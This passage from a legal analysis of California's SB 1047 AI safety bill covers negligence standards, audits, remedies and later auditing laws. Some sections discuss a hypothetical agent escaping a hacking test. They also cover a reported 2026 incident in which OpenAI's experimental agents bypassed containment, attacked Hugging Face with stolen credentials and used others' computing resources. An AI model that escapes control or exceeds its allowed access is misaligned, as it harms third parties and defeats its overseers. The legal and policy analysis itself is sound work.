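The bill would have required developers to avoid an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but it did not define that phrase either. In negligence law, reasonable care and unreasonable risk depend on each other. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law quoted in the notes to the standard instruction, describes negligence as conduct that falls below the standard set to protect others against "unreasonable risk of harm." A risk is usually unreasonable because a careful person would have reduced or avoided it.

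This works well enough for the protocol, where the bill used both phrases, but less well for the ban on using or releasing a dangerous model, which applied no matter how careful the developer had been. Suppose a developer has taken every worthwhile precaution and a 0.5 percent chance of a $5 billion harm remains, for an expected loss of $25 million. If the model would benefit the public by $2 billion, a court that weighed costs against benefits would probably allow its release. A court could instead have read the ban as setting a maximum level of risk, whatever the benefits. If that maximum were 0.1 percent, the developer could not release the model.

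The first reading fits ordinary negligence law and counts a product's usefulness in the developer's favor. The second makes the ban cover more conduct that other duties don't, since a developer that failed to take worthwhile precautions would usually have broken those duties already. But the second reading would also have required a court to choose a number that the legislature had not set. Courts would probably have preferred to weigh risks against benefits, while treating a risk of mass deaths as very hard to outweigh.

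The bill was also unclear about whether to count risks that would exist without the developer's model. The fifth company to release a model with a certain ability could have argued that it added little danger, because attackers could already use the other four. The definition of critical harm weakened that argument by not treating information from other covered models as public, but did not rule it out, since a court might still have considered how much one more release increased the risk.

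### Objections to a negligence standard

Much of the legal scholarship on AI is critical of the negligence standard, but the critics disagree about whether it requires too much of developers or too little.

One complaint is that the standard is too vague to follow. *Unsettled Law* points out that it is hard to identify reasonable precautions for a technology with so many uses. Choi adds that programmers have tried and failed for years to agree on what counts as reasonable software development. He sees some hope for AI because its few developers use similar methods, but he describes early attempts at standards as vague and diffuse.

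Ramakrishnan sees flexibility as an advantage because these models can do so many things, which is the same reason others see it as a problem. According to the ALI Adviser's summary of the article, only negligence is broad enough to cover internal use, poor security for model weights and the release of open models, all of which SB 1047 addressed. A narrower rule would be easier to apply but would miss some of these situations. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes such a rule for AI agents, under which a court would check whether the developer had built in specific features for keeping users involved. For example, a coding agent may need permission to edit files or run commands. Judges and juries could check for these features without much technical knowledge. But permission requests would do nothing to stop someone from stealing the weights, and little to stop a user who wants to build a weapon.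 SB 1047 offered a compromise by requiring each developer to turn the general standard into specific rules that outsiders could check.

A related objection concerns hindsight. Fathom, an organization where Dean Ball is a fellow, sympathizes with the juror who must decide whether the tests a company chose ten years earlier were reasonable. It expects the field to change so quickly that companies would learn little from a verdict about what to do next. A harm that had a 1 percent chance of happening also looks much more likely after it has happened. The bill's records would have helped a court see what the developer knew at the time, because they included the dated protocol, every revision, and the test results. The court would also have had less need to look back if the state sued before any harm occurred.

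Developers may claim that a particular harm was unforeseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against accepting this claim too readily from companies that confidently predict their products' benefits. The warning is fair, although it is easier to predict that a model will be useful to programmers than to predict which rare misuse will kill people. Choi notes that the law requires a developer to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the precise way it comes about.

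Ball objects more broadly in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that any liability regime for frontier AI would in practice become strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. He regards AI as a basic technology like electricity and points out that American law gives providers of such technologies considerable protection when others misuse them. His concern is plausible for lawsuits after a catastrophe, when a jury will want someone to pay. But Choi finds that American courts have tended to move from strict liability back toward rules based on fault, which gives some reason to doubt Ball's prediction. SB 1047 also required courts to consider how careful the developer had been.

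Weil (2024) argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that developers of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harms their models cause. Under negligence, the developer in the filter example may lawfully skip the filters if they would cut the risk by only 0.3 percentage points. The public then bears the whole 1 percent risk, an expected loss of $50 million. Strict liability would make the developer pay for any resulting harm, which would give it a reason to look for better precautions that no court had required.

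Choi doubts that strict liability would work if developers do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, because it would then only punish them. Ramakrishnan's point about benefits also applies, since a developer that pays for all of a model's harms but receives only part of its benefits may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. These objections are weaker for mass casualties than for ordinary harms, because many people would think it better to hold back too much than too little when mass casualties are possible.

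Neither kind of liability works properly if the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could spend $20 million to cut the chance of a $100 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving to society is $100 million, so reasonable care requires the precaution. But the company can lose only what it has, so its expected saving is $10 million. If it cares only about money, it will skip the precaution and risk bankruptcy.

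*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent and focuses on AI disasters that are very large but still insurable. SB 1047 did not require developers to carry insurance. It relied instead on duties that the state could enforce before anyone was hurt and while the developer still had money. This was probably the bill's best answer to the risk that a developer could not pay for the harm it caused, though it depended on the Attorney General noticing a missing precaution in time.

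The lack of settled practice is the objection most likely to fade. *Operational Agency* suggests that courts could look at concrete design choices, such as how robust a model's safeguards are and what human oversight its developer provides. Ramakrishnan reports that courts have begun to hear the first major group of injury cases about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most current AI products are built on. Many of these cases concern chatbots and suicide, so courts may learn a good deal from them about conversations with vulnerable users but very little about stolen model weights or biological weapons.

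### What the bill added to the existing duty

Developers already had to take reasonable care under section 1714, but nobody can sue for negligence until someone has been injured. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* lists a duty of care, a breach of it and a resulting injury as the elements of a claim. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone, who may get a traffic ticket but is not liable for negligence. SB 1047 would have given the state a power similar to ticketing that driver, because its duties would have applied before any injury.

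The bill also required a written safety protocol, so a developer without one would have broken the law even if its engineers were careful. Negligence law doesn't require a developer to write down its safety rules, although a jury may later think it unwise not to. Mowshowitz considered this kind of transparency the bill's main addition to existing law. He thought the main differences after a disaster would have been that the court could examine the protocol and risk assessment, and that the Attorney General would clearly have had the right to sue.

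A state lawsuit over a missing shutdown system or an inadequate protocol, brought before any injury, would have avoided some difficult questions about causation. In an ordinary case, the victim of an attack has to connect it to the developer's carelessness. The developer can answer that the attacker caused the harm, perhaps by using a "jailbreak," a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow that defense only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that companies could not rely on it after building weak safeguards. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated the hijacking of a system as foreseeable.

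This combination of a negligence standard with duties in advance falls between two positions in the scholarship. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) considers what tort law could do before and after governments regulate AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, reads that paper as treating tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives, and argues that tort law should have the leading role. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits but concludes that lawsuits after the event are not enough. It calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce their risks. SB 1047's yearly audits would have partly met that call, although the developer would have chosen and hired the auditor.

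The bill might also have strengthened lawsuits by private victims, because it left their existing rights in place. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), a jury that finds that the defendant broke a safety law, and that the violation was a substantial factor in the harm, must generally find negligence unless the violation was excused. For example, a protocol might have required two people to approve access to the weights. If the company ignored that rule and a thief copied the model and used it in an attack, victims could have argued that the company broke its duty to implement the protocol "as written" and was therefore presumed negligent. This argument could have let victims who had no dealings with the company use its specific safety promises against it in court. It would have added little where the bill itself required only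 reasonable care, since the jury would have had to decide that question anyway.

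## The Frontier Model Division and what replaced it

A court would have judged a developer's protocol only if somebody sued. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 would also have had developers report to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The August 2024 amendments removed the division and split part of its work among an existing agency, a board of experts, the Attorney General and private auditors.

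### The division in the Senate and Assembly versions

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, the Frontier Model Division would have been part of the California Department of Technology. That department mostly oversees the state government's own computer systems, so it had no obvious experience supervising private AI companies.

Developers would have sent the division their safety determinations, protocols, yearly certifications and incident reports. Its staff would have reviewed the certifications and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. They would also have published anonymized incident reports, accredited private organizations to check developers' practices, and set up confidential meetings where competitors could share safety methods without breaking antitrust law.

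The division's greatest power would have been to issue guidance that many developers had to follow. A developer that could not make a positive safety determination would have had to implement all "covered guidance," which included applicable guidance from the division.

In June, the Assembly privacy committee moved the division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency, which contains the department. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) also describes a new five-member Board of Frontier Models that would have supervised the division directly. The governor would have appointed three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed one each. No seat required knowledge of weapons or cybersecurity, the subjects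 of two of the bill's critical harms.

The division kept its tasks of reviewing certifications and advising the Attorney General. It also gained the power, starting in 2027, to update the computing thresholds. Fees from developers would have covered its costs.

The committee's text also came closer than the enrolled bill to requiring approval in advance. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The state would have chosen which auditors could issue certificates, but no official would have approved individual models. In that sense, the committee was right to insist that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime." The certificate requirement did not apply to training. A developer had to send its protocol to the division but did not have to wait for an answer.

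### The August replacement

Calvin explained that the sponsors removed the division because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead." The amendments gave what he called its three most important responsibilities to the Government Operations Agency, which already existed. The agency had to complete each task by 1 January 2027 and repeat it every year:

- update the computing thresholds in the definition of a covered model;
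- issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm;
- write binding rules for auditors.

The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine and would have had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. The governor would have filled five seats, subject to Senate confirmation: a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee two people of any background.

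Members could not take instructions from anyone or have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The industry member could therefore hardly have worked for a developer of covered models and would more likely have come from a smaller company. The protection against political influence was weaker, because whoever appointed a member could dismiss them at any time.

The agency's guidance could include "more specific components of, or requirements under" developers' duties. Despite the word "requirements," developers only had to consider the guidance, whereas the March text required many of them to implement it. Ignoring the guidance without a good reason might still have counted against a developer in court.

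The enlarged board would have had more relevant expertise than the June board but less contact with developers. It would have approved general rules and had no duty to examine any company's plans, whereas the June board would have supervised an office that received individual protocols.

### One protocol under both designs

In the earlier example, a protocol clause let a company widen access to its model without further safeguards if the model answered at most 240 of 400 virology questions correctly. Suppose specialists would consider that limit far too high, because a model that answers 180 correctly can already help someone make a weapon. The table shows who could have noticed that the limit was too high.

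| Reader | What the reader would have received | Relevant expertise | Power to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division (June text) | The full protocol and any changes | Its own staff, under a board from industry, academia and open source | Advise the Attorney General |
| Accredited auditor (June text, from 2028) | What it needed to certify compliance | Had to meet the division's accreditation standards | Refuse a certificate, which would block use or release |
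| Attorney General (enrolled bill) | A redacted protocol, and the full one on request | Law, with no technical staff provided by the bill | Sue |
| The public (enrolled bill) | A redacted protocol | Anyone interested, including specialists | Criticize the company or alert the state |
| Yearly auditor (enrolled bill, from 2026) | Unredacted materials as necessary | Had to follow auditors' best practices, and later the agency's rules | Report violations and recommend changes |
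| Agency and board (enrolled bill) | Only the public copy | Board members who knew weapons, security and AI safety | Issue better general guidance |

Under the June text, the company could have sent its protocol to the division on Monday and started training on Tuesday. A staff member who knew some virology might have spotted the problem, especially if other companies' protocols set limits near 150. The division could then have raised it with the company or the Attorney General, but could not have ordered the company to lower the limit. The protocol might also have gone unread, since the committee's list of the division's tasks included a yearly review of certifications but not a review of protocols.

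The company could also have started on Tuesday under the enrolled bill, once it had released its redacted protocol. An outside virologist could probably have seen the limit of 240 but not the questions. Without knowing how hard the questions were, the virologist could not have judged whether 240 was too high. The Attorney General could have demanded the questions and hired an expert to assess them, but someone in the office would first have needed a reason to do so.

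The auditor was therefore the only outsider likely to routinely see both the limit and the questions. The requirements the auditor had to assess included adequate protections, so the audit should have covered the choice of 240 as well as the company's compliance with it. A firm without a virologist could easily have checked compliance and missed the bad limit.

### The annual audit

The bill required a developer of a covered model, from 1 January 2026, to hire a third-party auditor every year to examine its compliance with section 22603, which contained most of its safety duties. The auditor's report had to assess the steps the developer had taken to comply, identify any violations, and recommend improvements. It also had to assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority. The lead auditor had to sign the report, and the developer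 had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General.

The audit came too late to replace a review before training. The bill set no date within the year for the audit, so a company could have finished a training run lasting several months before its first one. A bad audit report would not have stopped the company from releasing the model, because the August amendments had dropped the certificate that the committee wanted to require from 2028.

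Calvin presented the new audit rules as an improvement, because the division would only have issued guidance that auditors could ignore. That is a gain, but the amendments also removed accreditation. The agency's rules were not due until a year after audits began, and until then auditors only had to follow "best practices," of which there were probably few. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent." They were opposing another auditing bill, but their description suggests developers would have struggled to find qualified auditors in 2026.

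The penalties for auditors contained an apparent drafting mistake. Section 22606(a)(3) let the Attorney General seek a penalty from an auditor who violated paragraph (6) of the audit provisions. That paragraph required developers to publish the audit report, so an auditor could not violate it. Paragraph (7) banned material misrepresentations by auditors, and Calvin's account shows that the sponsors meant to penalize those.

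A dishonest auditor could probably still have been penalized despite the mistake, because the same clause also penalized auditors who intentionally or recklessly violated any other paragraph of the audit provisions. Paragraph (7) banned only knowing misrepresentations, so almost any violation of it would also have been intentional.

The bill contained two similar slips. It referred auditors to subdivision (d) of section 11547.6 for the agency's auditing rules, but those rules were in (e), and (d) dealt with computing thresholds. It also limited the penalty to $50,000 for "a first violation of Section 22604," which applied to operators of computing clusters, not auditors. A court would probably have applied the same limit to an auditor's first violation. Later violations could have brought penalties of up to $100,000 each, with a maximum total of $10 million for related violations.

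### Whether AI needs a specialist regulator

The Assembly privacy committee began its 2024 analysis with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They warned that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that the companies' own governance would not change this. The warning is a reason to have someone outside the company read its safety protocol, though not necessarily a new state office. The argument for an office is that its staff could compare and learn from every developer's full protocol, while an auditor might see only its own clients' documents.

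Much of the later debate concerned SB 813, a California bill on AI auditing that at one point would have created a seven-member commission on AI safety standards. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that technical requirements written into a statute may be obsolete before they take effect, while a standing body can update them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in June 2026, proposing that the government regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block a release. The Frontier Model Division would not have had the power to block a release.

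The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It preferred established standards organizations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. This was a good argument against a commission with such a broad scope, but it is less convincing against the SB 1047 board, which dealt with a few very large models and a short list of catastrophic harms. Standards that take many years to write would also be little use for models that change every few months.

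The Chamber also worried that the commission's standards might become binding in practice without the public comment and court review that apply to regulations. SB 1047 required formal regulations for thresholds and audits, but its safety guidance raised the same concern because courts might have relied on it. TechNet warned that states would adopt conflicting standards. SB 1047 reduced that risk by requiring the agency's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with those of federal standards bodies, although another state could still have adopted different standards.

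### What the auditing laws of 2026 would add

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them on the grounds that they would create a separate Californian regime. The governor's office described the bills as the first such safeguards in the nation, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification, alongside Connecticut and Virginia.

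CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature later replaced this plan with the state commission, then removed the commission too in August 2026. As in 2024, lawmakers gave the Government Operations Agency work they had first planned for a new body.

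The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations." These are auditors that the agency recognizes as experts in assessing AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

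AB 1405 regulates auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law must first register with the agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work, and anyone who was responsible at the company for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. The audit team must have the specialized knowledge the audit requires. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General.

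These laws would fill much of the gap left by the loss of accreditation, and they cover auditors' independence in more detail than SB 1047 did. Registration is weak evidence of competence, since an auditor mainly has to describe its services and methods. Recognition under SB 813 is closer to the accreditation the division would have offered, because the agency has to judge the auditor's expertise.

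Neither law restores the audit requirement. SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or operating an AI model, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework." A draft of SB 53 required yearly audits of large developers, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the law in 2025. In September 2026 the governor signed a law requiring child-safety audits of companion chatbots, but that law has little to do with the catastrophic risks that SB 1047 addressed.

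The new laws also do not assign anyone in government to read the protocols. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, whereas SB 1047 also required the company to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General. The company with the limit of 240 could now hire a recognized auditor with a virologist on its staff, learn that the limit is far too high, and leave it unchanged. Neither auditing law would require the company to tell the state. The auditor must keep the report for ten years, so someone who sued the company after an attack might obtain it.

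## What the state could do before any harm occurred

After the August amendments, only the Attorney General could have sued a careless developer under SB 1047. For violations that had not yet injured anyone or damaged anything, the amendments ruled out most fines but made court orders easier to get than they had been in July.

### Remedies in July and August

The 3 July 2024 text of the California Legislature's *CA SB1047* allowed a fine for any breach of a developer's safety duties, even if the breach had no consequences. A court could issue an injunction ordering a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused death, injury, harm to property or theft, or if it constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety." Section 22606 of the enrolled bill removed this condition from injunctions and applied it to fines instead.

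| Remedy against a developer | Text of July 2024 | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | For any violation from 2026 onward | Only for a violation from 2026 onward that causes death, injury, harm to property or theft, or constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Injunction | Only if the model has caused such harm or constitutes such a risk | No harm condition |
| Shutdown or deletion of the model | Named, with the same condition as other injunctions | Not named, but a court could grant "any other relief" it deemed appropriate |
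| Punishment for a false compliance statement | Perjury | No perjury clause, but other laws on false documents still applied |
| Damages, including punitive damages | Available | Available |

Both versions also allowed declaratory relief, which is a ruling that the developer has broken the law. The July version applied the same harm condition to this relief as to an injunction, and the August version applied none.

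A court could have fined a developer for a violation even if the resulting harm was much smaller than a critical harm, the kind of disaster the bill was meant to prevent. The California Legislature set no minimum for harm to property, so a violation that caused a $10,000 loss would have qualified.

Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, said the new limit on fines responded to worries about "premature enforcement." He described the change to injunctions as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a judge grants an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. By his account, not every breach would lead to an injunction, even though the bill's text did not require harm for one.

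The bar may have been lower than he suggested, because the state would have been suing. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court set out a rule for cases under laws that expressly let a government body seek an injunction against violations. If the government shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that a temporary injunction would prevent more harm to the public than it would cause the defendant. The defendant can overcome this presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the harms to the public and the defendant.

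A judge's decision would have depended on what the state asked for. A training run that costs $150 million and lasts 100 days uses $1.5 million of computing power a day, so halting it would have hurt the developer badly. An order to write a missing protocol while training continued would have cost the developer far less, and a judge would have had less reason to refuse it.

Removing the words "full shutdown" and "delete" may not have taken away the power to order either one. Calvin wrote only that the bill no longer named them explicitly. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes an injunction as an order for a developer to "modify or cease its behavior," which could include turning off a model. A developer could have argued that the legislature removed the words because it did not want judges to give such orders. A court would probably have reserved the power for emergencies and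 used it reluctantly.

The perjury clause had also given the state a way to act before any harm occurred. The July version of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, a felony in California. An executive who knowingly lied in the certificate would have committed a crime even if the model never hurt anyone, but an honest mistake would not have been perjury. Calvin noted that after the amendment, existing law on false documents would still have made it illegal to lie in the new "statements of compliance."

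### The size of the penalty

The bill based a developer's maximum fine on the market price of the computing power used to train the model. For a training run that cost $150 million, the limits were

10% × $150 million = $15 million for a first violation,

30% × $150 million = $45 million for a later violation.

For the smallest new covered model, which cost just over $100 million, the penalty limits were about $10 million and $30 million. The percentages were the same in July and August. Salaries, data and the company's revenue did not affect the limits, so a developer that earned billions from a model would have faced the same maximum as one that earned nothing.

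For a first violation, the fine could be smaller than the cost of the precaution. The filters in the earlier example cost $20 million, and the fine for leaving them out was at most $15 million. If the developer thought it had an even chance of getting caught, its expected fine was at most $7.5 million. Damages after a serious accident could have been far larger than the fine, but if a breach had hurt no one, there would have been little or no loss to compensate.

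The legislature did not explain what made a violation "subsequent." Suppose a company breaks three separate duties and all three breaches contribute to the same accident. The Attorney General could have counted a first violation and two later ones, for a total of

$15 million + $45 million + $45 million = $105 million.

The company could have argued that a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already penalized an earlier one. All three violations would then have counted as first violations, limiting the total penalty to $45 million. The bill set no overall maximum for developers that would have settled the question, although it set one for auditors and cloud companies.

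The harm condition did not apply to auditors or cloud companies. A court could have fined a cloud company up to $50,000 for failing to ask a large customer for identification, even if no harm or danger resulted. But it could have fined the customer for training a covered model without a safety protocol only if harm or imminent danger followed.

### A company with no protocol

In the simplest case, a company spends $150 million training a covered model and never writes a safety protocol. The model turns out to be harmless.

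Under the July text, the company could have faced a fine of up to $15 million. But no court could have ordered it to write a protocol, because the model had not hurt anyone and posed no imminent risk.

Under the enrolled bill, the Attorney General would have had to show that training without a protocol was itself an imminent risk or threat, which would have been very difficult with a harmless model. A court could still have ordered the company to write, publish and follow a protocol before using the model or training it further. Disobeying that order would have been contempt of court, which carries its own penalties. A company that obeyed would mostly have had to do what the law already required, plus pay the state's legal costs if the court awarded them, so a company that expected nothing worse had little financial reason to write a protocol before the state noticed.

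The state might not have noticed a missing protocol. The bill required developers to publish their protocols, but people would notice that one was missing only if they knew about the training run. The state was most likely to find out from employees. The bill barred developers from preventing employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a suspected breach of the safety duties, and from retaliating against those who did. The same protection applied if an employee had reasonable cause to believe that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the employer had broken no law. Contractors, unpaid safety advisors and corporate officers counted as employees.

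Cloud companies were another possible source of information. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator of a large computing cluster to find out who the customer was, how it paid and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator had to keep records for seven years and give the Attorney General "appropriate records of actions taken" on request. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* interprets this as covering the operator's policies but not its customers' records. Under that interpretation, the Attorney General would have learned that checks took place but not who was training what.

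These rules also left out many clusters that were big enough for the job. A cluster counted only if it could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 of the H100 chips in the earlier example (fewer if the count includes faster, less precise arithmetic). A company could have rented 20,000 of those chips instead. At the effective rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations would then take

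10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

The company would have had to wait almost five months, and the owner of the chips would not have had to ask it anything.

### Stolen weights that nobody has misused

If thieves had copied the weights of a covered model but nobody had yet used the copy, the company would probably have had to report the theft. But if its security had been reasonable, it would not have broken the law, and a court could not have fined it.

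A small change in the bill's wording matters when poor security lets someone steal a model. The July text allowed an injunction when a "covered model" had caused theft. A stolen model has not caused its own theft, so a court could have ordered the company to improve its security only if the model posed an imminent threat. The enrolled bill referred instead to a "violation" that causes theft, and poor security can do that. Read this way, the bill allowed a fine of up to $15 million for the theft of a $150 million model's weights, even before anyone had misused them.

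If a company's own model weights were stolen, the Attorney General would probably have had the better argument for counting this as theft under the bill. The bill did not specify whose property had to be stolen, weights are valuable, and the legislature treated their theft as a safety incident. The company could have objected that the bill was about harm to other people, since it referred to bodily harm to "another human."

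The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order the company to fix its security, which would have protected the company's next model but not recovered the stolen copy.

### An agent that escapes a test

In the hardest case, a company tests an AI agent's hacking skills in a closed environment. The agent finds a way onto the internet, and staff stop it an hour later, before it enters anyone's computer.

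The escape alone would not have proved a violation, because careful companies can have accidents. The state would have had a clearer case if the protocol required someone to watch the test and nobody did.

To get a fine, the Attorney General would then have had to show that leaving the test unwatched was an imminent risk to public safety. The company would have pointed out that the danger ended within the hour. The Attorney General could have replied that the risk was imminent for as long as an agent able to break into a hospital's computers was loose on the internet. The bill did not specify when the risk had to exist or how likely the harm had to be. A court might have accepted the state's argument for a very capable agent, but it would have needed evidence about what this agent could have done.

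If the agent had also copied a few files from another company, the question would have been whether copying data that the owner still has is "theft or misappropriation of property." Harm to property would have been much easier to prove if the agent had damaged a system that someone had to repair.

An injunction would have been more useful than a fine here, because the company would probably run more tests. Under the enrolled bill, a court could have prohibited further tests until the company had repaired the environment and assigned staff to watch them. Under the July version, the court would first have had to find that the model was an imminent threat, which would have been difficult once the agent was back under control.

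### Anthropic's objection to acting before harm

In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic proposed replacing most pre-harm enforcement with liability after a catastrophe. It argued that AI safety was so new that scientists were still researching the best practices, and that the state could easily be wrong about which precautions deserved a fine. Anthropic wanted companies to decide what to put in their protocols. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care, which would give companies a reason to write good protocols.

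The letter left room for some pre-harm enforcement. The state could still act against a company that failed to write, publish or carry out a protocol, that made materially false statements about one, or whose model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The legislature accepted much of this. It removed the Frontier Model Division, limited fines, and made the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care. It also kept provisions that Anthropic had wanted to remove, including the required contents of the protocol and the rules for cloud companies. The enrolled bill was more lenient than Anthropic's proposal on one point. Anthropic would have let the state enforce the protocol requirement before any harm occurred, but under the enrolled bill a company without a protocol could be fined only if harm or imminent danger followed.

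Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, although it was not certain of this. It still had reservations about the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred. It considered this power much narrower than those in earlier versions of the bill but thought the state could overreach with it.

Supporters of stronger enforcement replied that a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late, because damages cannot undo deaths and a company cannot pay more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak deterrent for executives who sincerely believe their model is safe, because they do not expect to be sued. Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophic risks would have met this objection only if someone noticed the danger in time.

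Anthropic's point about immature science is a good reason not to fine a company for choosing one plausible test over another, but it hardly applies to a company that has no protocol, ignores the one it has, or hides a theft. A court can establish those violations without settling any scientific question. A better compromise would have allowed modest fines for them from the beginning and required harm only in disputes about whether a precaution was good enough.

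### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent's escape from a test, previously a hypothetical case, happened in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. Agents running on those models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

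In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that hundreds of agents coordinated their actions. OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases, but according to the state it deliberately leaves out or removes them in experiments. The state also claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were using other people's computing resources. OpenAI has maintained that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

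The known damage was limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Hugging Face believed they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI acknowledged in a report of 26 August that the models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of its own research systems. It promised more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

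The break-in also led OpenAI to ask California to toughen SB 53, the 2025 AI safety law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026).

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the break-in. The California Department of Justice announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state found OpenAI's response inadequate, complaining that the company sent mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

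Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on two older bodies of law that are not specific to AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI broke this law by promising careful monitoring and secure testing while failing to follow its own internal policies. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community. According to the state, OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

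The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It rejects the idea that the models simply went rogue. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

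OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The complaint's claims are allegations, and OpenAI disputes their portrayal of the company. Other labs' difficulties might support OpenAI's argument that a careful developer could have had the same accident, but they would not excuse a broken promise.

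The state wants orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the penalty would be

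80 × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $400,000.

If the state counted as a separate violation each of the roughly 700 agents that Xinhua reports, the penalty would be $3.5 million, at $5,000 per violation. It would take 3,000 violations to reach the $15 million that SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation with a model that cost $150 million to train. The state could reach 3,000 more easily by counting misled customers, because OpenAI has so many customers.

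### What SB 1047 would have added

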